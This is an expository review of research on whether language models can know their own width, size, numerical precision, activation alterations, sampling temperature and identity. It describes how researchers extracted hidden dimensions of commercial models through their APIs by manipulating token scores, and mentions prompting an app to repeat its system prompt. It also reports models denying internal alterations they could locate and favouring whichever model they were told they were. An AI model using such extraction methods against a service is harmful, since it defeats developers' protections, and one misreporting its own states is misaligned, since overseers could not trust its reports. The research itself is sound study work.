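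Even a model that knew its exact score would need the formula that relates scores to sizes. It couldn't work this out from its own behaviour, because the formula was fitted to 93 other models whose developers published their parameter counts. A later model might have memorised Li's formula from its training data, and could then apply it to what it observes of its own answers to learn something about its size that no document states. But someone with an answer key and the same formula could estimate the size more accurately from outside, and even that estimate would be uncertain by about a factor of three in each direction.

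### Reading the width from the output scores

A network's width can be inferred from its outputs much more exactly than its parameter count can. The last step of gpt-oss-120b computes 201,088 scores, one for each token in its vocabulary, from a hidden state of 2,880 numbers, so the scores cannot vary independently.

A toy network with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens shows why. Let the hidden state be (*x*, *y*) and the output lists (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). The four scores are then

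*x*, *y*, *x* + *y*, 2*x* − *y*

For every prompt, the third score is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is twice the first minus the second. Someone who saw only the scores for many prompts could find these relationships and conclude that two numbers determine all the scores.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, turned this into a method for finding the width *d* of a closed model. They send *n* random prompts, where *n* is larger than *d*, and collect the scores in a table **Q** with one column per prompt. The rank of **Q** is the number of columns that are not mixtures of the others, and it satisfies

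rank(**Q**) ≤ *d*

The number of independent columns in the table of scores equals the model's width unless part of the width goes unused. Computers round their results, so the surplus columns are never exact mixtures of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculate the table's singular values, which measure how much the scores vary in each independent direction, and look for the point where they suddenly drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the number of substantial singular values grew with each added prompt up to about 2,048 and then stopped.

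On five of six open models, the method found the width to within one dimension. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but appeared to have 757. Carlini and colleagues traced this to the model's final hidden states, which vary in only 757 directions. GPT-2 Small is a natural example of the equivalence argument, since its output does not reveal the other 11 dimensions.

The method also worked on commercial models. It gave widths of 1,024 for OpenAI's ada and 2,048 for babbage. It also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $200, though the paper does not publish the width. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently estimated it at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

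This takes far more access than an ordinary conversation provides. For a width of 4,096, a researcher needs the scores of more than 4,096 tokens after each of more than 4,096 prompts, or at least 16.8 million scores. No commercial service known to Carlini and colleagues returned full lists of scores, but some returned log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens and let developers raise chosen tokens' scores by a set amount. The researchers could recover a token's original score by raising it until the token appeared among the most likely ones, then subtracting the increase. They told the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the method or make it more expensive.

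A model answering a user does not receive its output scores, only the tokens that the surrounding program has sampled. If the model could run code and send prompts to a service that returned its scores, it could carry out the same analysis on itself, but any other program with that access could get the same number. A model with access to the files that contain its parameters could count them.

### From width to size and depth

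Knowing the width helps to estimate the parameter count only if the rest of the design is familiar. In a standard transformer of width *d*, the attention part of each layer has about 4*d*² parameters and the feed-forward part about 8*d*². A network with *L* layers therefore has roughly

*N* ≈ 12 · *L* · *d*²

parameters, not counting its embeddings and output lists. The table compares this rule with three real models. The layer counts for GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 7B come from *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023).

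| Model | Layers | Width | Size by the rule | Actual size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1,600 | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| LLaMA 7B | 32 | 4,096 | 6.4 billion | about 7 billion |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36 | 2,880 | 3.6 billion | 116.8 billion |

The rule fails for gpt-oss-120b because it assumes a single feed-forward part per layer, while the model has 128 experts in each. The size of gpt-3.5-turbo is uncertain for the same reason. Its estimated width matches LLaMA 7B's, so it would have about 7 billion parameters if it had the same design, but it could have many times more if it were a mixture of experts.

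Depth is harder still to infer. GPT-2 XL has more layers than LLaMA 7B, although it is less than a quarter of the size. Three models in Google's T5 family, with 0.8, 3 and 11 billion parameters, all have 48 layers. Models of the same width can also differ in depth. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists two Pythia models, with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters, that are both 2,048 wide, but the larger one has eight more layers. Even given its exact parameter count and width, a model would still need details of its family's design to work out its depth.

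### What models state about their size

Researchers have published very little on whether models state their own parameter counts correctly. The closest large test is *Another Blueprint In The Wall*, which ran 60 sessions with six frontier models. In these sessions, researchers asked each model about the limits of its current architecture and what it would prefer to become, then pressed it for more and more technical detail.

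In many answers, the model first warned that it had no access to its own implementation, then gave exact dimensions for an imagined successor. GPT-6 Astra proposed a width of 1,024 and a core that runs for up to 32 rounds. Grok 4.6 proposed 48 layers and a width of 4,096, and Claude Opus 5 calculated a total of about 10.6 billion parameters. These numbers are therefore not wrong answers about the models themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro introduced its design as a wish, but some of its later replies read as if they described the current model.

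The companies keep the true dimensions secret, so nobody outside them could have checked such statements, and the study does not establish how accurate the models are about themselves. The answers also depended on the prompt, which originally described an audience that included children. Without that audience, the proposed designs varied much more between sessions.

Open models would allow a proper test because their dimensions are public. The Pythia models are well suited to it, since they share a tokenizer and training data but range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Researchers could ask each one for its size and see whether the answers rise with the true values. The smallest models would probably not give usable answers, and even a rising trend would need careful interpretation. Larger models are generally better at recalling facts, so they might give larger numbers only because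 they are more familiar with the sizes of recent models. Researchers could remove part of this effect by comparing each answer with the same model's estimate for an unnamed typical model, much as *Strangers to Themselves* subtracts the average of other models.

Even if a model's internal activity carried information about its parameter count and shape, the model might still report them incorrectly. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) found that models could not report their numerical precision, although a probe could read it from their hidden states.

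A model with a name like gpt-oss-120b may get its parameter count right by taking it from the name. Researchers could check this by telling the much smaller gpt-oss-20b in its system prompt that it is gpt-oss-120b. If it then answers that it has about 120 billion parameters, it has taken the number from the name it was given.

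## Whether models can sense their own precision and changes to their computation

An idle layer adds parameters to a network without changing anything it computes. Quantization keeps the same number of parameters but rounds them to fewer bits. This slightly changes nearly every hidden state, so a model could in principle detect it.

Varying a model's precision directly tests whether it can learn facts about itself from its internal states. Researchers can run copies of one trained model at different precisions, ask each copy which precision it is running at, and check the answer against the setting they chose. The copies share the same training, so anything they learned from documents would lead them all to the same answer. If each copy correctly names its own precision, the information must come from the altered computation or from its effects on text the copy has written. The same reasoning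 applies when researchers add noise to a network or switch parts of it off.

### Asking copies of one model about their precision

A parameter stored in 16 bits can take one of 65,536 values. At 8 bits it can take one of 256, and at 4 bits one of 16. Quantization methods divide the parameters into groups, often of 128, and fit the available values to each group's range. If the parameters in a group lie between −0.8 and 0.7, the 16 values available at 4 bits are 0.1 apart, so a parameter of 0.234 becomes 0.2. At 8 bits it becomes about 0.235. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, does only this. GPTQ and AWQ also use sample text to limit how much the rounding changes the network's outputs.

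Izawa and colleagues used these three methods to make 8-bit and 4-bit copies of four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They asked the copies and the 16-bit originals whether they had been modified internally, whether their parameters were quantized, and whether those parameters had 16, 8 or 4 bits. Each question came in 240 versions that varied the wording and the order of the options. The models had to answer without reasoning first.

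A model that always answers "16-bit" is right about the original without detecting anything, so the test is whether the quantized copies answer differently from the original. The 8-bit copies did not answer differently. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B answered more often that it was quantized, while Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed. The 4-bit results also varied greatly with the quantization method, and their margins of error approached 20 percentage points. Izawa and colleagues attribute the changes to damage rather than awareness, which is plausible because some copies had lost much of their ability. Round-to-nearest at 4 bits lowered Qwen3-32B's score on a multiple-choice benchmark by 43.3 points, whereas GPTQ with groups of 128 lowered the four models' scores by only 0.3 to 4.3 points.

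The researchers then gave each copy some evidence of its own behaviour by placing an ordinary question, and the answer that same copy had written, before the question about precision. This did not consistently improve the results.

### What the text and the hidden states contain

The copies may have failed because their text contained no sign of their precision, or because they could not use the signs it did contain. To find out, Izawa and colleagues collected answers to 3,000 questions from the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of each model. They fed these answers to the 16-bit version and trained a linear probe on its hidden states to identify which version had written each one. The probe was right just under 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so the text contains very little for a model to observe. With Gemma-3-27B, the probe identified 47.6% of the 4-bit answers but did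 about as well as guessing on the 16-bit and 8-bit answers.

Training models to judge the text directly gave a similar result. After fine-tuning on labelled examples, they identified the precision behind a single answer about 38% of the time. When given three answers to the same question, one from each version, they picked the one with the requested precision about 60% of the time, up from about 33% before training. Most of the gain came from 4-bit answers, which they recognised more than 85% of the time. In ordinary use, however, a conversation contains text from only one version of the model, so the model can't make this comparison.

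Hidden states contain far more information about precision. Izawa and colleagues gave the three versions identical prompts and trained a probe to identify the version from the hidden state at the last token. At the embedding layer, which they had not quantized, the probe scored 33.3%, which is chance, because the hidden states there are the same in all three versions. After the first quantized layer, it was right almost every time. Its accuracy fell in the last third of the network but stayed above 80%. The information is mainly in the direction of the hidden state. A probe that received only the direction did as well as one that received the full state, while a probe that received only the magnitude reached about 60% at best.

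### Training a model to report its precision

If the hidden states contain the answer, training might teach a model to state it. Izawa and colleagues froze the parameters of the three versions and added a small set of new ones, called a LoRA adapter, which all three versions shared. They trained the adapter to minimise

loss = −⅓ [ log P₁₆("16-bit") + log P₈("8-bit") + log P₄("4-bit") ]

where P₈, for example, is the probability that the 8-bit version gives to an answer. The prompt is the same in all three cases. If the differences inside the network had no effect, the three versions would give the same probabilities, which cannot add up to more than 1. The best the adapter could then do is to give each answer a probability of one third, for a loss of log 3, or about 1.1. Anything better has to come from the internal differences.

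Accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and later reached 100%, even on 20 wordings not used in training. As a check, the researchers repeated the training for two of the models, using three identical 16-bit copies, and accuracy never rose above chance.

But the adapter did not generalise well beyond the quantization used in its training, GPTQ with groups of 128 parameters. With the adapter applied, 8-bit copies made with AWQ or round-to-nearest identified themselves as 16-bit. Accuracy also fell sharply on GPTQ copies with groups of 64 or 256, and training on GPTQ and AWQ together did not solve the problem. After training, the 16-bit versions also became more likely to identify themselves as quantized.

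Each method seems to leave its own traces in the hidden states, and the adapter learned which trace goes with which label. To recognise an unfamiliar method, a model would probably need a reference, such as a record of its hidden states without rounding. Ordinary training does little to encourage a model to form one. Izawa and colleagues suggest training models to memorise such a reference, or to reason about the traces before answering. They tested neither idea, and larger models that reason first may do better.

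### Noise in a single sentence

If researchers alter only part of a prompt's processing, the rest can serve as a reference. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) used this approach with eight open models of 8 to 36 billion parameters. The researchers applied dropout or Gaussian noise in every layer, but only at the tokens of one sentence. Dropout with a rate of *p* sets each number in a list to zero with probability *p* and multiplies the others by 1/(1 − *p*), which keeps the average the same. With a rate of 0.5, the list (2, 4, 6, 8) might become (4, 0, 0, 16). Gaussian noise adds a random number to each entry, usually small and equally likely to be positive or negative.

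In the easiest test, the prompt contained the same sentence twice, labelled A and B, and the model had to say which one the researchers had altered. When the alteration was strong enough, every model was right at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%. Someone who saw only the prompt could do no better than 50%, because the text was the same whichever sentence the researchers altered.

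A model could also pass this test if the alteration drew its answer towards the altered sentence, whatever the question. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore altered one of two different sentences and asked, for example, which was about animals. A model that always chose the altered sentence would have been right half the time. All eight models scored at least 95%, except at very high alteration strengths, which the researchers left out of their later tests. They also checked whether the models assigned the altered sentence a low probability, and most did not.

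A harder test used only one sentence and asked the models whether the researchers had altered it. When there was no alteration, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strength of alteration, most models answered yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and at least 95.9% for noise. Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma4-31B and Olmo3.1-32B did less well. The models rarely answered yes when asked whether an English sentence was in French, so the alteration did not simply make them agree with everything.

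Olmo3.1-32B almost always denied that anything had happened, even though it could locate the altered sentence. Its developers have published versions from several stages of training, so the researchers could trace how this behavior developed. The version without conversational training could already locate alterations better than chance. A later stage, which trained the model on preferences between answers, made it answer "no" more often to any question without a clear answer, including whether a coin had landed on heads. Its denials therefore seem to reflect a general habit of answering "no", and are poor evidence that it lacks information about the alteration.

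In the hardest test, models had to identify which of the two changes the researchers had made. Most did slightly better than chance overall, but only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate for both changes as the strength increased. Qwen3-32B nearly always answered "dropout", which hid most of the effect. When the options were the synonyms "masking" and "jitter", it recognised noise up to 86.7% of the time. Fifty unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced no similar pattern. According to their technical reports, none of the eight models was exposed to either change in training, and Fornasiere and colleagues cannot explain how the Qwen models connect the words to what happens in their hidden states.

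### A study that found no detection

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, reached the opposite conclusion with eight open models of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara gave each model questions from ordinary benchmarks, altered one component of the network (the hidden state at layer 16 in the main tests) while the model processed them, and asked it whether its computation had changed. Each altered run had a matching "sham" run with the same question and no alteration.

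The result is an AUROC of 0.5007. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher score for "something changed" than a randomly chosen sham run, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. If the answers are only yes or no, and models say yes in a share *H* of the altered runs and a share *F* of the sham runs, then

AUROC = ½ + (*H* − *F*) / 2

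An AUROC of 0.5007 therefore means that the models said yes only 0.14 percentage points more often after an alteration. It comes from 11,216 pairs of runs with two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. With so many pairs, Ferrara could calculate that the true AUROC is almost certainly below 0.5015. A separate test of all eight models also gave a chance-level result, but it had only 508 usable pairs. Two of the eight failed to give a readable answer in about 80% or more of their runs, so the test provides little evidence about those two.

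The alterations left traces that linear probes could detect. A probe at layer 16 distinguished altered from unaltered runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B, and probes at later layers made no errors on the 48 test cases. Ferrara also fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report alterations in 400 random directions. On 100 new directions, the fine-tuned copy detected every alteration and raised no false alarms. The procedure can therefore register a correct report, although this copy had been trained on exactly this kind of change.

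Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B answered in almost every run that nothing had changed, but its stated confidence varied. In the eight-model test, that confidence averaged 0.86 in unaltered runs and 0.62 in altered ones, with an AUROC of 0.647. Ferrara selected this model as the best of the eight, so the size of the effect may be partly luck. Even so, some information about the alteration seems to have reached the model's output without changing its yes-or-no answer.

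### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every part of their design, and neither cites the other.

| | Fornasiere and colleagues | Ferrara |
|---|---|---|
| Size of models | 8 to 36 billion parameters | 0.5 to 15 billion parameters |
| Alteration | Dropout or noise in every layer, at one sentence | Zeroing, scaling or suppressing one component |
| Strength | Adjusted to each model | Several levels for two models, one level for most others |
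| Question | Which sentence was altered, whether one was, or how | Whether the computation had changed |
| Answer | One letter, after the words "the answer is:" | A structured reply that a program had to read |
| Main controls | Unaltered sentences and unrelated questions | Sham runs, random alterations and a copy that saw only the text |

Only Llama-3.1-8B was tested in both studies, and its results do not conflict. It scored at chance in Ferrara's test and was one of the three weaker models when Fornasiere and colleagues asked about a single sentence. It did well only when it could compare two sentences.

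The form of the question probably explains part of the difference. A model that habitually says no gets an AUROC of 0.5 on Ferrara's test, however much its hidden states change. It can't fall back on saying no when it has to choose between sentences A and B. Olmo3.1-32B is a clear case of a model that denies alterations but can locate them, and Qwen2.5-7B's drop in confidence suggests that it may be another.

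The type of alteration probably matters too. Fornasiere and colleagues chose alteration strengths at which the models could locate the change but still understand the text. Their method worked slightly better when they altered only the first third of the layers, so a model can detect a change that doesn't affect the whole network, though a third of the layers is still much more than one component.

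Ferrara's control runs support this explanation. GLM-4-9B reported a change in 4 of 88 unaltered runs and in 6 of 90 runs with the intended alteration. When Ferrara pushed the hidden state in a random direction, the model reported a change 38% of the time. Ferrara takes this as evidence that models respond to disturbance in general and have no access to the particular component. But dropout and noise are also general disturbances, so for this model the two studies may largely agree. The random push might also have made GLM-4-9B more likely to say yes to anything. Ferrara did not test this by asking unrelated questions, as Fornasiere and colleagues did.

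Models may fail to notice quantization because they have no unaltered processing to compare it with. Even in the single-sentence test, the rest of the prompt went through an unaltered network, so the model could compare the two. Quantization affects every token in the same way from the start of the conversation. Fornasiere and colleagues list quantization among the changes they would like to test next.

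### The dispute over sampling temperature

Temperature works by dividing the network's scores before the program draws a token. If *s*ₜ is the score for token *t*, the probabilities are proportional to

exp(*s*ₜ / *T*)

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the program picks the higher-scoring token 88% of the time, and at 1.5 only 66% of the time. High temperatures therefore produce more surprising text.

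In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) use temperature to argue that models can introspect in a modest sense. They count a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process connects that state or mechanism to the report. This rules out many reports that sound introspective. When they asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, it said that it had read the poem aloud several times. Gemini cannot read aloud, and its description most likely imitates what human writers say about their work.

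Comșa and Shanahan judge a second case differently. They asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a sentence about elephants and then say whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "high". The temperature influenced the sentence, which in turn influenced the answer, so the model's report meets their definition. They offer this as an illustration and note that the model's judgement was not always accurate.

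*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* argues that this definition is too easy to meet. It compares the model to a patient who has their temperature taken while asleep. If the patient wakes up, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever, the report is causally linked to the fever, but few people would call this introspection. The paper proposes a stricter definition, in which a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation.

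In the test with factual and crazy sentences, four models from OpenAI and Google wrote at 21 temperature settings between 0 and 2. Whatever the real setting was, they nearly always reported a high temperature after a request for a crazy sentence and a low one after a request for a factual sentence. Three of the four also said "high" more often after writing about unicorns or murlocs than after writing about elephants. Models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's, and neither kind of judgement was more accurate than guessing.

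Models are very unlikely to have privileged access to their temperature, because the program applies it after the network has computed its scores. The hidden states behind the first token of an answer are therefore the same at every setting. After that, the temperature affects the hidden states only through the tokens the program has picked, which any reader can see. Comșa and Shanahan point out that a reasoning model could write its sample text in private before it answers. The user would not see this evidence, but a third party could still get the same kind of evidence by prompting the model.

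Alterations to hidden states are different because they need not change the visible text. In the tests by Fornasiere and colleagues, a model that locates the altered sentence has information that no reader of the prompt has. Whether it also meets the stricter definition depends on who counts as a third party. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that a simple probe could easily tell dropout from noise, so a researcher with access to the hidden states could probably get the answer with as little computation. A user who sees only the conversation would still have to rely on the model's report.

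### Whether detecting an anomaly is introspection

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) think privileged access is not enough and add a second condition, which they call second-order computation. The network must form a representation about its own representations, such as "my normal state was manipulated", and base its report on that. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the hidden state becomes unusually large, which could detect interventions reliably without monitoring the state as such.

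They apply this to a well-known experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, where the researcher alters a Claude model's hidden states by adding a direction that represents a concept, then asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. Sometimes it does, and it rarely reports one when nothing was injected. But the model only has to tell normal runs from altered ones, so it could succeed by noticing that something is unusual.

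Singh and colleagues therefore added runs in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but injected nothing into its hidden states. The original result held for Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, but both models also described many of these runs as injections. The researchers then asked the models whether the prompt had changed, their internal states had changed or nothing had changed. Llama-3.1-70B was close to chance and mostly picked the internal change, while Qwen3-32B mostly said nothing had changed. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' success is consistent with a general sensitivity to anything irregular.

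This is a serious problem for anyone who reads a model's "yes" as a report specifically about its hidden states. Defenders have several possible replies. The first, which Singh and colleagues partly concede, is that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where a disturbance came from, just as a person can feel dizzy without knowing why. Confusing the two kinds of intervention therefore doesn't show that the model lacks introspection, and Singh and colleagues say only that the evidence for it is insufficient.

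Defenders can also point to the finding by Fornasiere and colleagues that two Qwen models could tell dropout from noise, and did so better as the changes became stronger. Both changes are irregular, so detecting that something was wrong would not be enough to name the right one. One of the models was Qwen3-32B, which had failed to tell injections from prompts. Singh and colleagues could answer that each change leaves its own signature and that the network has a first-order route from that signature to the word for the change. The experiments do not rule this out.

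Second-order computation may be unnecessary for reporting facts about a model's specification. A simple detector that reliably reported "8-bit" would give users correct information that they could not get from the text. Such a detector could fail under new conditions, as the adapter did with a different quantization method. A model that relies on a general sense of irregularity can also be wrong, because a strange prompt can trigger that sense. Researchers could test for this by giving a model two sentences, one with odd wording and one with noise added to its hidden states, and asking which sentence's internal processing had been altered.

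## What models say when asked which model they are

Renaming a network, unlike quantizing it, leaves its hidden states unchanged. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a Russian-language page that reproduces the English system prompt of the Claude app. Fable 5 has additional safety measures, and only approved organisations can use Mythos 5. If those measures run outside the network, the model cannot tell from its internal states which of the two names applies and has to get the name from text.

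### Why training text describes earlier models

A model's pretraining text usually ends months before its launch, as it did for the gpt-oss models. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 but says the model's knowledge is reliable only up to the end of January 2026, so its training text describes earlier Claude models.

Because of this timing problem, a model is more likely to get its version wrong than its family. Companies keep a name such as Claude or GPT for many versions, so old web pages are still right about the family and the company that makes it. A model that relied on them would probably name a predecessor. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang et al., 2024) cites user reports that GPT-4 had identified itself as GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. A new company's model can't rely on old pages even for its family, because almost everything on the web about AI assistants concerns the company's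 competitors.

A model may reject its correct name. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) showed ten models a text and asked them to pick its author from a list of the same ten models. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that the option "gpt-5" could not be real because OpenAI had not released it yet, a claim consistent with its training text.

### How correct names get in

After pretraining, developers can train a model to give its name by writing examples in which a user asks "Who are you?" and the assistant answers correctly. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, had once appeared to tell a user that OpenAI developed it. When Li and colleagues tested Spark in 2024, it answered every question about its identity with the same few sentences, which named Spark and iFlytek. This uniformity suggests deliberate training, although a program that intercepts these questions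 would have the same effect.

Developers can also put the name in the system prompt, which they can rewrite on the day of release without retraining the model. The third way is to let the model look up documentation while answering. Anthropic's documentation site suits this well because, as Willison points out, adding ".md" to a page's address returns it as plain text that a language model can easily read. But a model needs to have its name before it can look up its specification, because it can't tell from reading a page about Claude Opus 5 whether it is Claude Opus 5.

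### Where wrong names come from

Since ChatGPT's release, people have posted large numbers of chatbot conversations online, many of which include the chatbot's name. Suppose a model's pretraining text has 1,000 replies to "Who are you?", of which 900 contain the name ChatGPT, 90 contain Claude and 10 contain the name of the model's own family. Without further training, the model would give its own family's name about 1% of the time. iFlytek gave a similar explanation for Spark's mistake, saying that widely used training data contained links to OpenAI.

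The language of the question can also affect the answer. Li and colleagues describe a report that Google's Bard, when asked in Chinese, confirmed that the Chinese company Baidu had developed it and denied that Google had. Chinese text about assistants probably mentions Baidu far more often than English text does.

Training on another model's outputs is a more direct source of wrong names. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", because this costs much less than training from scratch. If some of those answers include the teacher's name, the student learns to give that name as its own. The developer can delete sentences such as "I am Claude", but may miss less obvious references.

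Li and colleagues tested whether wrong names come from copying by comparing how often different models used each part of speech, such as nouns and verbs, when answering the same questions. Versions of the same model were very similar, while models that gave a wrong name generally differed from the models they named. They conclude that the confusion comes from hallucination rather than copying. The comparison is good evidence that these were not other companies' models under new names. It cannot rule out distillation, because training on a few thousand of another model's answers could teach a model the wrong name without making its grammar match the other model's.

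### Direct questions and leading questions

Li and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of what they call identity confusion. They tested 27 models on up to 77 questions about each model's name, maker and similar facts, often in a language other than the main one of the developer's country. Seven models (26%) gave at least one confused answer. Testing stopped at a model's first mistake, so this figure does not measure how often the models were wrong.

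They also surveyed 208 users about seven kinds of task, such as writing and education. The number willing to keep using a model fell by between 35% and 41% after identity confusion, depending on the kind, and by 14% after an arithmetic error.

By late 2025, most models could name their own family when asked directly. Bai and colleagues asked ten models "Who are you?" ten times each, and nine of them named the right family every time. The exception was GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which called itself Claude in half of its answers. When asked what each model was, the other models also recognised GLM less reliably than any other family, which suggests that little had been written about it.

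Leading questions were harder. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models which model they were, then which version of Claude, Gemini and GPT they were. At least two of the last three questions have a false premise for any model. The researchers asked each question ten times in the ChatGPT app and 20 times per model through the developers' programming interfaces (APIs), with no system prompt in the APIs.

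| Model | Asked which model it was | Asked which version of Claude it was |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in the ChatGPT app | ChatGPT or GPT-4 | Said it was not Claude |
| GPT-4o through the API | Usually "based on" GPT-4 | Claude 2.0, with one exception |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash through the API | Trained by Google, with no model name | Usually Claude, trained by Anthropic |
| Four reasoning models through the API | Right family nearly every time | Right family nearly every time |

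The difference between GPT-4o in the app and GPT-4o through the API probably comes from the system prompt. When Lehr and colleagues asked the app to repeat its prompt, the first sentence was "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI." But the two may differ in other ways, and the researchers could not inspect either.

The four reasoning models were o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. They named the right family in 314 of 320 trials and refused to answer in two of the other six. There was no system prompt, so they must have learned the family name in training. None gave its exact model name, as we would expect from the timing problem if developers train a model on its family name but not its version. Reasoning may have helped them detect the false premise, but they were also newer than the other two models, so they may just have had more training on their identity.

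### STEMMA

Training a model on questions like "Who are you?" may not help it answer questions that look quite different. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested this on 16 models with 12 indirect prompts. In one, the model has to finish a sign from a museum exhibit about itself, set fifty years in the future, that begins "This creation was developed by". In another, it has to say which organisation a film detective would accuse of making it. Three prompts include pictures. Most of the prompts came with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", which contains no name.

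They ran each prompt in ten separate conversations, for a total of 120 per model, or 90 for models that cannot process images. If a model avoided the question, a second language model asked up to three follow-up questions, each more direct than the last. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the conversation and sorted it into one of four groups:

- *C*, the model gave its correct identity;
- *D*, it directly claimed a false one, as in "I was built by OpenAI";
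- *H*, it gave a false one only in a hedged or fictional way;
- *N*, it gave no clear identity.

With each letter standing for the number of conversations in that group, the two main measures are

strict rate = *D* / (*C* + *D* + *H* + *N*)

lenient rate = (*D* + *H*) / (*C* + *D* + *H* + *N*)

If a model identifies itself correctly in 60 of 120 conversations, directly gives a false identity in 30, gives a false identity with hedging in 12, and gives no identity in 18, its strict rate is 25% (30 of 120). Its lenient rate, which also counts the hedged answers, is 35% (42 of 120).

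| Model | Strict rate (%) | Lenient rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 82 | 96 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 74 | 92 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 66 | 81 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3 70B | near 0 | near 0 |

Newer versions did much better. The strict rate fell from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus, and from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for Kimi K2.6. Krishna and Jain suspect that the developers improved their training on identity, but have no direct evidence.

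The rates depend heavily on the judge. Krishna and Jain collected no human ratings for comparison. When they checked some of the verdicts themselves, they found that the judge did not consistently separate direct claims from hedged ones, which makes the strict rate less certain. The lenient rate's weakness is that it includes fiction. A story in which a detective accuses OpenAI may reflect which AI company is most famous rather than what the model would say about itself when asked plainly.

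When models named the wrong company, they most often named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Krishna and Jain see this as a possible sign of distillation, but describe their evidence as only correlational. These companies' chatbots are also among the most discussed on the web, so training on ordinary web text would produce a similar list. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same teacher's answers, after removing every reference to the teacher from one copy's data. If only the copy trained on the unfiltered answers then claimed to be the teacher, its false identity would have come from distillation.

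### Recognising oneself or repeating a label

A model that answers "I am Claude" may only be repeating what its training or prompt contained. Researchers can test this by putting a false name in the prompt. Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was "Gemini Flash, a large language model trained by Google". They then gave it a list of words such as "me", "mine" and "they", and asked it to write either "GPT" or "Gemini" after each one. They ran each condition 240 times. The table shows how often a model wrote its real name after words like "me" or the rival's name after words like "they". A model with no preference would score 50%.

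| Model | Rival | Real name in the prompt (%) | Rival's name in the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Gemini | 98.1 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | Claude | 98.9 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT | 81.0 | 44.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude | 76.9 | 4.3 |

In three of the four cases, the models almost completely adopted the false name. They also adopted an invented one. When the prompt contained GPT-4o's real name, the model linked "GPT" with positive words and "Kingo", a model that does not exist, with negative words 92.3% of the time. When the prompt named the model as Kingo instead, that rate fell to 0.1%.

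The name the model was given also affected its practical judgements. GPT-4o rated, on a seven-point scale, a proposal for security software that ran on either GPT or Gemini. When told it was ChatGPT, it gave the GPT version an average of 5.74 and the Gemini version 5.62. When told it was Gemini, it gave the GPT version 5.60 and the Gemini version 5.88.

Lehr and colleagues argue that this is more than role-play, because the effect hardly changed when they also told the models to be neutral and unbiased. But a model can try to be neutral while playing the role of Gemini, so this control does not rule out role-play. They chose these two models for the main experiments because both were unsure of their identity without a prompt. A model trained thoroughly on its own name might resist a false one, though four other model families also shifted towards the false name or adopted it fully.

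The result shows that a name in the prompt can override whatever a model has learned about itself. To show that a model recognises itself, researchers need a task that it cannot solve with a name alone. Bai and colleagues tried this by having ten models each write 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Each model then read every model's texts and judged whether it had written each one. Always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time, but the models averaged 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones.

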